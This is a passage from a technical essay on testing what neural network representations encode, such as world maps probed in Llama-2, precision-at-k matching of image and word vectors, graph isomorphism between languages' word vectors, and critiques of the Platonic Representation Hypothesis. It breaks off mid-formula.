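On Garg's scale, Llama-2's probes cover 63 to 77 percent of the distance above the spelling floor for the world and the United States, so spelling can't explain those results. Scoring above the floor doesn't establish that the model holds a world map, though, because a predictor that guesses the average location of each place's country would cover about 91 percent of the distance. In New York, the probes' R² was 0.22 for the smallest model and 0.36 for the largest. The confidence interval for the spelling floor there is 0.29 to 0.37, so there is no clear sign of a street map.

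If static vectors predict coordinates well, that shows where the information could have come from, but not whether it is arranged like the Earth, since word statistics could themselves contain a map. Barenholtz's comparison helps test whether Llama-2 goes beyond word associations, while the country-mean predictor is a more direct test of whether there is a map at all.

### Order inside countries

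The correlations of 0.35 and 0.23 probably understate what Llama-2 encodes about positions within countries. Barenholtz removed the part of the activations that a linear map could predict from the country label, then trained a new probe on the remainder. Its R² was at most 0.01, as expected when countries account for nearly all the variation in coordinates. But within countries, its predictions correlated with the true positions at 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude.

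The increase makes sense because a probe trained on the full vectors gets nearly all of its possible improvement from identifying the country, so its weights are fitted to that task. When the country information is removed, the weights can instead be fitted to the order within each country.

Word associations explain some of this order. After Barenholtz also removed what static word vectors could predict beyond the country, the correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39. Removing the same amount of variation at random left them at 0.54 and 0.52. So most of the order inside countries remains after removing both the country label and what the static vectors predict, as far as linear methods can detect. This is the best evidence in Barenholtz's own data that Llama-2 has more than a list of countries.

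Gurnee and Tegmark's probes for places in the United States also suggest that the models encode more than a place's country. A country label can't distinguish between these places, but R² was 0.80 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.86 for the largest. Barenholtz didn't analyse these places. However, the models may know which state each place is in, and predicting each state's mean location would probably do well too.

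That reply can be repeated for counties and then for towns, and each time the labels become a better approximation to a map. Gurnee and Tegmark themselves conjecture something similar, that the model has a mesh of reference points at several scales and represents each place as a combination of the nearest ones. The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Both allow for labels of some kind, and the question is whether the labels for neighbouring regions are closer together in the network than the labels for distant ones.

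### Leaving out a country or a continent

If the probe memorises where each country is, it should fail on a country missing from its training data. With the simple code above, a new country would have a 1 in a position for which the probe had learned no weight, so the probe would predict the overall average location for every place in that country.

Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when training the probe. For the largest Llama-2 model, proximity error more than doubled, from 0.07 to 0.16, but stayed far below the 0.5 for random guesses. They observed that the probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but not at the right absolute position.

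A baseline of 0.5 is too easy to beat. If places filled a disc evenly and the probe put every unfamiliar one at the centre, proximity error would be only about 0.3. An error of 0.16 is still lower, so the vectors contain information that relates a new country to familiar ones. That information could be just a label for the region. If the network marks Portugal as southern European as well as Portuguese, a probe trained without Portugal can still place it near Spain and Italy. Gurnee and Tegmark accept that such a hierarchy of labels could explain their result, and call the test weak evidence.

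Barenholtz left out whole continents, which removed the help from neighbouring countries, and every representation failed the test. Llama-2's R² fell from 0.89 for both coordinates to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, which is worse than always predicting the average. The static vectors for whole places scored −0.03 and −0.68. When the Americas were left out, Llama-2's median longitude error there was 152 degrees. Latitude predictions for Asia were much closer, with a median error of 6.5 degrees.

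The results of both tests fit well with the idea that the model stores a hierarchy of place labels. When a country is left out, its region is still familiar, but a left-out continent has nothing familiar around it. A true map could also fail the continent test, though, if it is curved.

Suppose a network arranges places along a half-circle according to their longitude θ, which runs from 0 to 180 degrees, so that each place has the vector (cos θ, sin θ). The farther apart two places are, the farther apart their vectors are, so a distance-order test would find no mistakes. A linear probe trained to predict longitude from places at 0, 30 and 60 degrees fits all three perfectly with the formula 30 − 30 cos θ + 52 sin θ, but it predicts 60 degrees for a place at 180 degrees.

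Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, describe language models' maps as curved sheets. A linear probe's failure on a continent left out of its training therefore shows that the probe can't extend the map to that continent, but it doesn't show that the model has no map.

Longitude adds a difficulty of its own. Fiji and Samoa are neighbours, but they lie on opposite sides of the 180-degree meridian, so their longitudes differ by about 350 degrees. An ordinary probe treats them as almost a world apart. *More than Correlation* trained probes to minimise the distance over the Earth's surface instead. For latitudes φ₁ and φ₂, longitudes θ₁ and θ₂ and an Earth of radius r, that distance is

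2r · arcsin √( sin²((φ₁−φ₂)/2) + cos φ₁ cos φ₂ sin²((θ₁−θ₂)/2) )

With this change, the map from the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo separated countries that had overlapped before. A better probe can therefore produce a better map from the same vectors, which is another reason not to credit the whole map to the network.

### Measuring distances without a probe

A distance-order test on the countries' average vectors avoids the problem because it is not trained on the countries' locations. A pure country code, which represents only which country a place is in, makes all the distances between countries equal, so every comparison is a tie and τₐ is 0. A trained probe would still reach 0.96 on the same vectors.

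*More than Correlation* ran a test like this on its two small models, using 100 countries and calculating a separate Kendall's tau for each country's distances to the others. The average tau was 0.20 to 0.21, depending on the distance measure, so about 60 percent of the comparisons were in the right order. The paper reports that tau was statistically significant for only 5 of 20 countries and describes the findings as not highly robust. Probes trained on the same models produced recognisable world maps.

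We would expect this gap if probes supply much of the layout, but the test may have underestimated the models. The researchers padded each prompt to a fixed length and averaged the vectors over all its tokens, so the distances could partly reflect how long a name was. The theory of Karkada and colleagues also implies that even a network that had learned a perfect map from word statistics might get a low tau.

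Their theory starts from how often two place names occur near each other in text. Let Pᵢⱼ be that frequency for names i and j, and let Pᵢ and Pⱼ be the frequencies of the names on their own. Static word vectors are trained so that the inner product of two vectors approximates log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ), which measures how much more often the names occur together than chance would predict. Karkada and colleagues assume that this quantity depends only on the distance d between the places, through some function C(d). In the ideal case, with enough dimensions, the squared distance between two word vectors is then

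‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖² = wᵢ·wᵢ + wⱼ·wⱼ − 2wᵢ·wⱼ = 2C(0) − 2C(d)

If nearby places occur together more often than distant ones, the distance between two places' vectors rises with the distance between the places themselves. The order of distances is then exactly right, with no probe and no computation beyond counting words.

Distances between the vectors need not be proportional to distances on the Earth. For a model of the American states, Karkada and colleagues let C fall exponentially, as e^(−d/20) with d in degrees. They chose the value of 20 by eye, so the figures that follow are only an illustration. Places 5 degrees apart are at 47 percent of the largest possible distance between vectors, places 20 degrees apart at 80 percent and places 40 degrees apart at 93 percent. Beyond that, all places are almost equally far apart, much as in the code that only names the country. A little noise would scramble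 the order of the long distances but not of the short ones. Most pairs of countries are far apart, so a tau over all of them could be low even if every country had the right neighbours.

Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on the 48 contiguous states. They computed the principal components of the states' vectors, without using any coordinates, and coloured a map by each state's value. In Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, the leading components varied smoothly across the map, as they did in static word vectors and in the theoretical model. They compared the maps by eye and left out Gemma's first component because it mainly marked states whose names have two tokens, such as West Virginia. A raw distance-order test would have included that component. Still, unrelated labels for the states would not produce such smooth variation.

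Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, used very few coordinates. They chose two pairs of places from opposite ends of the range, subtracted one vector from the other in each pair and added the two differences to get an axis. Then they ranked other places by the cosine similarity between their vectors and this axis. Four places don't provide enough information to locate all the countries. If the vectors encoded only which country a place is in, every place outside the countries of those four would get the same score.

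For sites around the world, the ranking from a Google embedding model, which turns a text into a single vector, had a tau of 0.62 with latitude and 0.80 with longitude, meaning that about 81 and 90 percent of the comparisons were in the right order. This is good evidence that the model represents how countries are laid out relative to each other, although the longitude ranking may follow something that varies with longitude, such as language or religion. The test also used only famous sites, and the method placed the Statue of Liberty far from New York, perhaps because it has so many replicas.

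Feuerstein and colleagues also looked for signs that the model represents longitude as a loop. They divided populated places into three stretches, from Manhattan to Budapest, Budapest to Tokyo, and Tokyo across the Pacific to Manhattan. The taus were 0.79, 0.45 and 0.85, respectively. On a flat map cut at the 180-degree meridian, Los Angeles is farther from Tokyo than Manhattan is, so an axis from Tokyo to Manhattan would put American places in reverse order. The high tau for the Pacific stretch counts against such a map. But the input included country names, as in "Manhattan, United States", which makes the test easier, and the researchers say only that the model may represent a loop.

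Newer models can link coordinates to countries. *GPSBench* (2026) gave models raw coordinates and asked for the place. Gemini-2.5-Pro named the right country 96.8 percent of the time and the right city 23.0 percent. A country label with no position attached would not help with this task. The low figure for cities is weaker evidence of a coarse map than it looks, since a model that is off by 30 kilometres may name the wrong city.

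As with GPT-4's colour ratings, however, correct answers don't show how the vectors are arranged. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) clustered models' internal vectors for locations across a region and coloured a map by cluster. After the researchers tuned GPT-OSS, an open text-only model, on descriptions paired with written coordinates, its clusters did not form coherent areas on the map. When they supplied position as a continuous signal instead of text, the clusters formed connected regions.

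## What changes when an exact match is relaxed to a near match?

A test that accepts only exact answers fails a city placed 30 kilometres from its true position just as it fails one placed on the wrong continent. Researchers therefore often relax the test. They may accept the right item anywhere among the k nearest candidates, or any position within a set distance of the true one. They may also score how similar two neighbour graphs are instead of requiring them to be identical, or compare distance matrices while ignoring differences among very small distances and among very large ones. Each rule allows a different kind of error, so passing it supports a different claim about the network.

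### The right answer among the k nearest

*Precision at k* is the share of items whose correct counterpart is among the k nearest candidates. When k is 1, only an exact match counts, so the nearest candidate must be the correct one. With a larger k, up to k − 1 wrong candidates can be nearer than the correct one, so a high score no longer shows that the network can tell an item from its close neighbours.

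If n candidates are in random order, the right one is among the first k with probability k/n. A score of 20 percent at k = 100 is therefore 20 times chance with 10,000 candidates, twice chance with 1,000, and equal to chance with 500.

A network can score far above chance (k/n) without matching individual items. Suppose 10,000 items fall into 100 groups of 100, and the network's vector for an item encodes only its group. The 100 nearest candidates are then the members of the right group, in random order. Precision is 100 percent at k = 100, a hundred times chance, but it drops to 10 percent at k = 10 and 1 percent at k = 1. To rule this out, researchers can compare the score with what the groups alone would give, or check whether precision falls in proportion to k.

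### Matching pictures to words

Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2024), in *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, used precision at k to compare vision models with language models. For each of 5,942 concepts, they averaged a vision model's vectors for many images and a language model's vectors for the concept's name in Wikipedia sentences. They then rotated the image vectors onto the word vectors by *Procrustes alignment*. If matching columns of the tables A and B hold the image vector and the word vector for the same concept, this method finds the matrix R that minimises

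‖RA − B‖, subject to RᵀR = I

The condition restricts R to rotations and reflections. The singular value decomposition BAᵀ = UΣVᵀ gives the solution, R = UVᵀ. Rotations and reflections leave all distances unchanged, so R can't rearrange the image vectors the way a linear probe can rearrange countries.

Li and colleagues fitted R on 70 percent of the concepts and tested it on the rest, with 79,059 candidate words. In the best result, which paired the image classifier ResNet-152 with the 30-billion-parameter language model OPT-30B, a correct word was among the 100 nearest for 64.1 percent of the concepts. Chance is 0.15 percent, slightly more than 100/79,059 because some concepts have several accepted names. Aligning the images with only the length and frequency of each word gave at most 0.6 percent.

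According to Li and colleagues, 100 neighbours correspond roughly to a broad class of meanings, and 10 neighbours to synonyms and grammatical forms of one word. If the models shared only the broad classes, the alignment would find the right class of 100 words for 64.1 percent of concepts but order the words in it at random. Precision would then be about 6 percent at k = 10 and 0.6 percent at k = 1. The reported precision is much higher, at about 5 percent for k = 1. For k = 10, the paper gives a fifth in one passage and a third in another. The models therefore share more than broad classes, although the alignment usually misses the exact word.

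A second test shows how a large k can hide a much weaker result. Li and colleagues fitted the alignment on 1,337 nouns and tested it on 196 verbs. The 1,690 candidate words were those nouns and verbs plus 157 adjectives. An alignment that could only tell that a word was a verb would rank all 196 verbs first, in random order, so the correct verb would be in the top 100 about 51 percent of the time.

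| Precision for verbs (%) | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.06 | 0.6 | 5.9 |
| Knowing only that the word is a verb | 0.5 | 5.1 | 51.0 |
| MAE-Huge | 0.5 | 8.7 | 49.5 |
| SegFormer-B5 | 1.0 | 10.7 | 56.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.0 | 13.8 | 61.2 |

All three vision models score far above chance at k = 100, but knowing the part of speech would be enough to explain most of this. The scores at k = 10 are better evidence that the alignment carries over to the meanings of verbs. At k = 1, there are almost no correct matches.

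Precision rose steadily with the size of the language model, with no sign of levelling off, and rose less with the size of the vision model. For ResNet-152 and OPT-30B, precision at 100 was 57.2 percent for names with one meaning but 25.4 percent for names with four or more. This makes sense because averaging a word's vectors over many sentences mixes its meanings. Li and colleagues also measured *dispersion*, the average cosine distance between the vectors in each average. Precision fell from 70.5 percent for the third of concepts with the least varied images to 58.4 percent for the third with the most varied. It fell from 67.6 to 43.7 percent between the thirds whose word vectors varied least and most across sentences.

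### A position within a set distance

Accepting any match within a fixed radius allows a different kind of error than accepting any match among a fixed number of candidates. A circle of 50 kilometres may contain hundreds of wrong places in a crowded region and none in an empty one. A match within the radius therefore doesn't show whether a network can tell neighbouring places apart, but it does limit how wrong the distances can be. If every item is within r of its true position, the distance between two items is off by at most 2r, so any two pairs whose true distances differ by more than 4r must be in the right order.

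With a radius of 500 kilometres, for example, the network must place Madrid closer to Paris than to Moscow, because those distances differ by about 2,400 kilometres. It could still wrongly place Madrid closer to Paris than to Lisbon. Model P places every town within a kilometre of its true position but gets the nearest neighbour of town c wrong.

The guarantee holds only if every item is within the radius. Llama-2's probe has a median error of 758 kilometres, but half of the places could still have very large errors.

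The chance baseline for a near match depends on the accepted radius instead of the number of candidates. A random point on a sphere of radius R lies within a distance r of a given place with probability sin²(r/2R), which for the Earth is 0.15 percent at 500 kilometres and 3.8 percent at 2,500. Places in a typical dataset cluster on land and in a few countries, so a fairer baseline comes from shuffling the network's predictions among the places and counting how many still fall within the accepted radius.

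### From identical graphs to similar ones

Another exact test links each item to its nearest neighbour, once in the world and once in the network, and compares the two graphs. They are *isomorphic* if some one-to-one pairing of their items preserves every link and adds none. On the real road, the graph has two separate links, a–b and c–d. In model P it is the chain a–b–c–d, so the graphs are not isomorphic, although P has a Kendall's tau of 0.87. In model Q, where the members of each pair have swapped places, the graph is the same as on the road, although tau is only 0.2.

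Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić applied this test to static word vectors in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2018). Other researchers had found word translations without a dictionary by aligning the vectors of two languages, assuming that the graphs were approximately isomorphic. But even the graphs of the ten most frequent English nouns and their German translations failed the test. In ten samples of frequent English nouns and their Spanish translations, only one pair of graphs passed.

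A single changed link can make two graphs non-isomorphic, so Søgaard and colleagues introduced a graded score. Let A be a table with a 1 for every linked pair and a 0 elsewhere, and let D be a diagonal table with each item's number of links. The *Laplacian* of the graph is L = D − A. Its eigenvalues, the factors by which L stretches certain special vectors, summarise how the graph hangs together. If λᵢ and μᵢ are the eigenvalues of the two graphs, from largest to smallest, the score is

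Δ = Σ (λᵢ − μᵢ)²

The sum runs over the largest m eigenvalues, where m is the smallest number that covers 90 percent of the total in at least one of the graphs. Isomorphic graphs score 0, and a higher Δ means the graphs are less similar. The eigenvalues are 2, 2, 0 and 0 for the road and about 3.41, 2, 0.59 and 0 for model P. Two eigenvalues are enough for both, so m = 2 and Δ = (3.41 − 2)² + (2 − 2)² = 2.

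Across eight language pairs, Δ correlated at about −0.89 with the share of words that the alignment translated correctly. English and Spanish had the lowest Δ, 2.07, and 82 percent of translations were correct. For English paired with Estonian, Finnish or Greek, Δ was between 5 and 7.3, and almost no translations were correct. Eight pairs is a small sample, and those three failures account for much of the correlation.

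The score no longer depends on which word corresponds to which. Δ is 0 for model Q even though every town has the wrong position. Different graphs can also have the same eigenvalues, so even a Δ of 0 does not establish that the graphs are isomorphic. The score can therefore support only the claim that two languages have graphs of a similar overall shape.

That similarity also depends on how researchers produce the vectors. *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2020) reports that Δ drops sharply when the vectors have fewer dimensions. When Søgaard and colleagues went from 300 to 40 dimensions, the share of correct translations rose from almost nothing to 15 percent for Finnish but fell from 82 to 50 percent for Spanish. Fewer dimensions can remove both peculiarities of one language and details that translation needs. When the researchers trained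 the English and Spanish vectors with two different algorithms, the alignment found no correct translations, although the Spanish vectors still did well on a test of word similarity.

Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard (2020), in *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?*, later attributed most of the differences between languages to small amounts of text and short training. Spanish vectors trained on a small sample were as hard to align with English as Quechua vectors were. So a high Δ can reflect poorly trained vectors instead of a real difference in how two languages organise meaning.

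One of the graded measures in that paper correlates the sorted lists of word similarities from the two languages. If each list is sorted separately, a high score shows only that both languages have about the same mix of close and distant pairs. Model Q would get a perfect score because its six distances are the same numbers as on the road, even though they belong to different pairs.

### Ignoring the smallest and largest distances

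*Topological RSA* is RSA with two thresholds that Lin and Kriegeskorte apply to the distances between items. Distances below the lower threshold l become 0, distances above the upper threshold u become 1, and a distance d between the two becomes (d − l)/(u − l). Mistakes in the order of the distances below l, where items are very similar, or above u, where they are very different, then have no effect.

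They tested this on brain scans of 24 people who had looked at 62 images. They tried to identify each of eight visual regions in one person by finding the closest match to its matrix among the average matrices from the other 23 people. The most accurate setting put l at the 40th percentile of the distances and u at the 65th. This setting turns three quarters of the distances into 0 or 1 but preserves most of their ranking, because the order of two distances is lost only if both are below l or both are above u, which happens in 0.40² + 0.35², or 28 percent, of cases.

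Matrices that came close to just separating neighbours from non-neighbours identified regions about as well as matrices that kept nearly all the distances (p = 0.43 for the difference). Matrices that registered only the very closest neighbours did worse. Lin and Kriegeskorte also identified layers in ten copies of a nine-layer image classifier, each trained from a different random start. The first two kinds of matrix again did equally well when there was little noise, but the matrices with fuller distances did better when there was more. This counts against one reason for using thresholds, that they reduce the effect of noise. Much of the information in the full matrix was unnecessary for these tasks, but removing it brought no clear gain.

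Thresholds can make a test more sensitive to some differences. Lin and Kriegeskorte simulated 40 points along a figure eight whose strands meet in the middle, and 40 along a nearly identical shape with a small gap there. The full distance matrices are almost the same. With the lower threshold l at 0 and the upper threshold u very low, the thresholded matrices differ clearly, because only the first shape has close neighbours across the middle. Thresholds can also hide differences. For stimuli on a ring, such as lines at every angle, a neighbour graph may show the ring but not that the brain represents some angles more finely than others.

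### Aligning pictures and captions without examples

Li and colleagues needed matched pairs to fit their rotation, and all the algorithms they tried without such pairs failed. More recent methods have succeeded without them. In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) matched ten classes of images to their names using only the distances between the image classes and the distances between the names, much as Kawakita and colleagues did for colours. With the vision model DINOv2, 80 percent of the matches were correct on one dataset and 100 percent on another, compared with 10 percent by chance. Accuracy fell with more classes, even though the researchers had used the true pairing to choose sets of classes whose distances agreed well.

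In this search, a nearly optimal pairing often got many of the matches wrong. In one comparison on ten classes, the best pairing had an average distance error of 0.32 and matched every class correctly. Another solver reached an error of 0.55, compared with 1.81 for random pairings, but matched only 38 percent of the classes correctly.

*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) matches individual photographs and captions instead of classes. The method first divides the photographs and the captions into 30 clusters each and pairs the clusters whose mutual similarities agree best. It then alternates between pairing individual items and computing the Procrustes rotation for those pairs. The photographs and captions used for this came from separate halves of a dataset, so no photograph's own caption was among the captions.

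They scored the result by the share of captions that are closer to a photograph than its own caption is. This *rank error* is 0 for a perfect match and 0.5 by chance, and it equals about 1 minus the average of precision at k over all possible k. It therefore falls even when the right caption moves only from 5,000th place to 2,000th.

An alignment that only sorted items into g equal groups would have a rank error of about 1/(2g), because on average half of the right group would rank ahead of the right caption. The rank error therefore gives a rough idea of how fine an alignment is. Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, improved on the method by pooling the vectors of several vision models and several text models before looking for a rotation. The table also includes CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images.

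| Alignment of photographs and captions | Rank error | Captions ahead of the right one, per 10,000 | Equal groups with the same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.5 | 5,000 | 1 |
| Schnaus and colleagues (2026), no pairs | 0.154 | 1,540 | 3 |
| Yin and colleagues, no pairs | 0.0099 | 99 | 51 |
| Rotation fitted on 41,391 pairs | 0.0036 | 36 | 139 |
| CLIP | 0.0006 | 6 | 833 |

The average error of 0.154 is well below chance, but an alignment that only sorted scenes into three kinds would do about as well. Yin and colleagues count an alignment as failed if its error is above 0.05, which is the error from sorting scenes only into ten equal groups. By that standard, none of their 105 alignments failed, compared with 68 when they aligned each vision model with each text model separately.

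Exact matches are much rarer. On a different set of 1,000 photographs with five captions each, the pooled alignment placed a correct caption nearest for 22 percent of photographs, compared with 0.1 percent by chance and 36 percent for the rotation fitted on pairs. An alignment that matched only groups would have to sort the photographs perfectly into about 220 groups to reach 22 percent. The pooled alignment therefore finds more than broad categories, and a minority of large errors probably raises its average rank error.

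The method failed for radiology images and for molecules, where the rank error stayed at chance. A rotation fitted on known pairs lowered the error to 0.15 for radiology images and 0.056 for molecules, so the two sides did share some structure, but the search scored wrong alignments better than the right one.

### When a near match is a different claim

An exact match implies a near match under all of these rules, but this shows little, because it also implies a match when k equals the number of candidates, which any network would pass. A rule is better judged by how little structure a network would need to pass it. With a small radius, the claim is still about positions, at a lower resolution, because a match still fixes the order of all distances that differ by enough. Once the radius is as large as a country, a network that represents only which country each item is in can pass, so the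 claim is about groups.

Precision at k changes in the same way when k approaches the size of a group. For the verbs, precision at 100 could come almost entirely from matching the part of speech, so it supports a claim about word classes. For the 5,942 concepts, precision at 10 and at 1 is too high to come only from matching groups of 100, so a near match still supports a claim about individual words, though a weaker one than an exact match would. GPT-3.5's near misses among the colours likewise support a weaker claim about individual colours.

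Spectral similarity is a different claim even when the match is exact, because it does not depend on which items correspond. *Neighbour overlap* is the average share of an item's k nearest neighbours that two systems have in common. It depends on which items correspond, but does not reflect the order of distances beyond those neighbours.

Sometimes an exact match was the wrong standard. A picture of a car fits "car" and "automobile" equally well, and a caption about a surfer on a wave may fit dozens of photographs. When Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues fitted their alignment using photographs from one dataset and captions from another, the average rank error rose only from 0.154 to 0.236. Because none of those photographs had a true caption in the other dataset, the method could not recover hidden pairs and had to rely on similarities between kinds of scenes, which was the claim under test.

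The choice of k can also change which model scores highest. In Li and colleagues' tests on verbs, on adjectives and on a mixture of word types, ResNet-152 had the lowest precision of the three vision models at k = 1 and the highest at k = 10 and k = 100. Results reported for only one value of k would not show this change in ranking.

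## Do different models come to share distances, or only neighbours?

Researchers can compare a network's distances between cities or colours with a table of true distances, but no such table exists for most of what networks represent, such as photographs of street scenes or sentences about politics. They can still compare two networks with each other. Some treat agreement between networks as evidence about the world, just as two witnesses who have never met but give the same account probably saw the same event.

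*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different kinds of data and for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners know real things only by their shadows. Photographs and sentences are like the shadows, and the hypothesis is that capable enough models recover the same reality behind both.

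### Why models might converge

Huh and colleagues expect convergence partly because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. They also expect larger models to be more likely to find the best representation, and to tend towards simple solutions when several fit the data.

They then prove a version of the claim for an idealised world, a sequence of events that a camera turns into photographs and a writer turns into sentences. Each event has exactly one photograph and one sentence, so neither loses any information. A *contrastive* model learns to distinguish observations that occur close together from observations paired at random. With enough data, its vectors for two observations a and b satisfy

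f(a)·f(b) = log( P(a,b) / (P(a)P(b)) ) + c

where P gives how often a and b occur, together and separately, as in Karkada and colleagues' theory of place names, and c is a constant. Two photographs occur together exactly as often as the two sentences about the same events, so the logarithm is the same for both models. The constant cancels in the squared distance, f(a)·f(a) + f(b)·f(b) − 2f(a)·f(b). The two models must therefore agree on every distance, which is much more than agreeing on which items are close.

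Real photographs and sentences don't correspond one to one. For example, no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues accept this, and suggest that agreement is limited by how much information the photographs and sentences share.

They ran a small test of the theory on colour. They counted which colours occur within four pixels of each other in photographs, and separately took language models' vectors for 20 colour words. Both produced roughly the same layout of colours as CIELAB. They avoided the linear regression that Abdou and colleagues had used, because it distorts distances and overfits easily with only 20 colours.

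Their main evidence came from 1,024 Wikipedia images with captions. They gave each image to a vision model and its caption to a language model, then measured neighbour overlap. If N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the k nearest neighbours of item i in models A and B, the overlap among n items is

(1/n) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

The overlap expected by chance is k/(n−1), or about 0.01 for the k of 10 that Huh and colleagues used. Language models that predicted text better overlapped more with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16, so even that pair shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is poor agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

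They had first tried centered kernel alignment (CKA), which depends on all the distances, and found only a very weak trend. They judged CKA too strict, since it may not matter exactly how a model relates an orange to Bill Gates. Testing neighbours instead is reasonable, but it means they support a claim about all distances with evidence about neighbours.

### Neighbours, trees and inner products

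Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought CKA into the study of neural networks. Subtract the average vector from all of a model's vectors, and let Kᵢⱼ be the inner product of the results for items i and j. Let Lᵢⱼ be the same quantity for the other model. Then

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √( Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ² )

The score is 1 if rotating or reflecting one set of vectors and scaling it uniformly gives the other. Stretching a single direction can change the score, even when the next layer undoes the stretch. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this sensitivity. They proved that a score unaffected by every invertible linear map can't distinguish between layers that have at least as many independent dimensions as items.

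A *minimum spanning tree* connects all the items with the smallest total length of links. To build it, start with the shortest link and keep adding the next shortest, skipping any link between items that are already connected. These are the same steps as in single-linkage clustering. A tree on n items has n − 1 links, so if T_A and T_B are the sets of links in the two models, the *tree overlap* is

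|T_A ∩ T_B| / (n − 1)

The four towns at kilometres 0, 1, 5 and 8 show how these scores can disagree. Model P puts them at 0, 1, 4.2 and 8, and model Q at 1, 0, 8 and 5.

| Compared with the road | Neighbour overlap (k = 1) | Tree overlap | CKA | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 0.75 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Model Q | 1 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.20 |

The road's tree is the chain a–b–c–d. Model P has the same tree, but c's nearest neighbour is b instead of d. Model Q gives every town the right nearest neighbour but connects the two pairs through a and d instead of b and c.

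### Subtracting chance agreement

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argued that a model's size can raise its similarity scores even if it shares nothing with the other model. CKA between unrelated random vectors grows roughly with the number of dimensions divided by the number of items. That ratio reached 8 in the comparisons of images and captions. The chance level of neighbour overlap doesn't depend on the number of dimensions.

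The number of layers causes a second problem. Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reported the best score. A 12-layer and a 32-layer model allow 384 comparisons, and the best of 384 scores will be higher by luck than the best of 100.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images and captions many times. Each time, they applied the same shuffle to all layers and recorded the best score over all pairs of layers. Let t be the threshold that only 5 percent of these scores exceed. The *calibrated* score is

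(s − t) / (1 − t)

where s is the real score, and it is 0 if s falls below t. A perfect score stays at 1.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For a score based on the best rotation between the two sets of vectors, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that emphasises small distances showed no agreement after calibration, which suggested that the models agree on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart those neighbours are.

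Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*, that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, because models that agree on all distances must also agree on neighbours. This is only guaranteed when the distances agree exactly. Model P, for example, has a CKA of 0.99 with the road but still gets a quarter of the nearest neighbours wrong.

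### What happens with millions of images

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1 percent. In a collection this small, a photograph of a car may have the same neighbour in two models because there is only one other car. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept the 1,024 images as starting points but searched for their neighbours among up to 15 million. With so many candidates, the nearest neighbour in a vision model can be a car in the same pose, while the nearest in a language model is a caption that names the same make of car.

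When the collection was enlarged, the neighbour overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for ten neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 for one. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 on the enlarged collections, so a larger collection doesn't by itself eliminate agreement. The overlap between vision and language models also stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the collection, always comparing the nearest 1 percent.

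An overlap of 0.008 is about 12,000 times the chance level for 15 million images. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every scale, so beating chance by a large factor doesn't establish convergence. The overlap probably also overstates the agreement, because most of the remaining matches in the examples they inspected were near-duplicate photographs that their filter had missed.

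The link between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models also depended on how many images and neighbours were compared. With a million images, stronger language models no longer agreed better with vision models on the ten nearest neighbours, but they did on the nearest 1 percent. Even on the original 1,024 images, agreement levelled off among newer models when Koepke and colleagues measured ability by reasoning tests, though it partly kept rising when they used tests closer to plain text prediction.

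Short captions might explain the disagreement, since they omit most of what a photograph shows. Koepke and colleagues had a model write captions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes. Agreement increased with caption length but stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. With long captions, CKA between vision and language models reached 83 to 92 percent of its value between two vision models, while RSA reached only 51 to 58 percent.

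They conclude that images and text share a coarse layout but arrange the details differently. Some of their numbers fit this poorly. For photographs within a single class, RSA between images and text was 77 to 85 percent of the level between vision models. For the distances between class averages, it was 0.79, about 84 percent of the 0.94 between the least similar vision models. Images and text therefore agreed about as well on fine distinctions within a class as on coarse distinctions between classes, relative to the agreement between vision models.

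### A global test that ignores distances

Gröger and colleagues compared a local score that ignores lengths with global scores that use them, so either difference could have produced their result. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) introduced tree overlap to separate the two. A spanning tree connects the entire collection, so the score is global, but it counts only the links that two trees share and ignores how long those links are.

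On the same 204 pairs of models, tree overlap was above chance for every pair after calibration and generally grew with model size. Across the pairs, it correlated with neighbour overlap at 0.968. You and colleagues took this as evidence that agreement extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

They then required the lengths to match as well. After putting the distances in both models on a common scale, they multiplied each shared link by

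exp( −|log(d_A / d_B)| / s )

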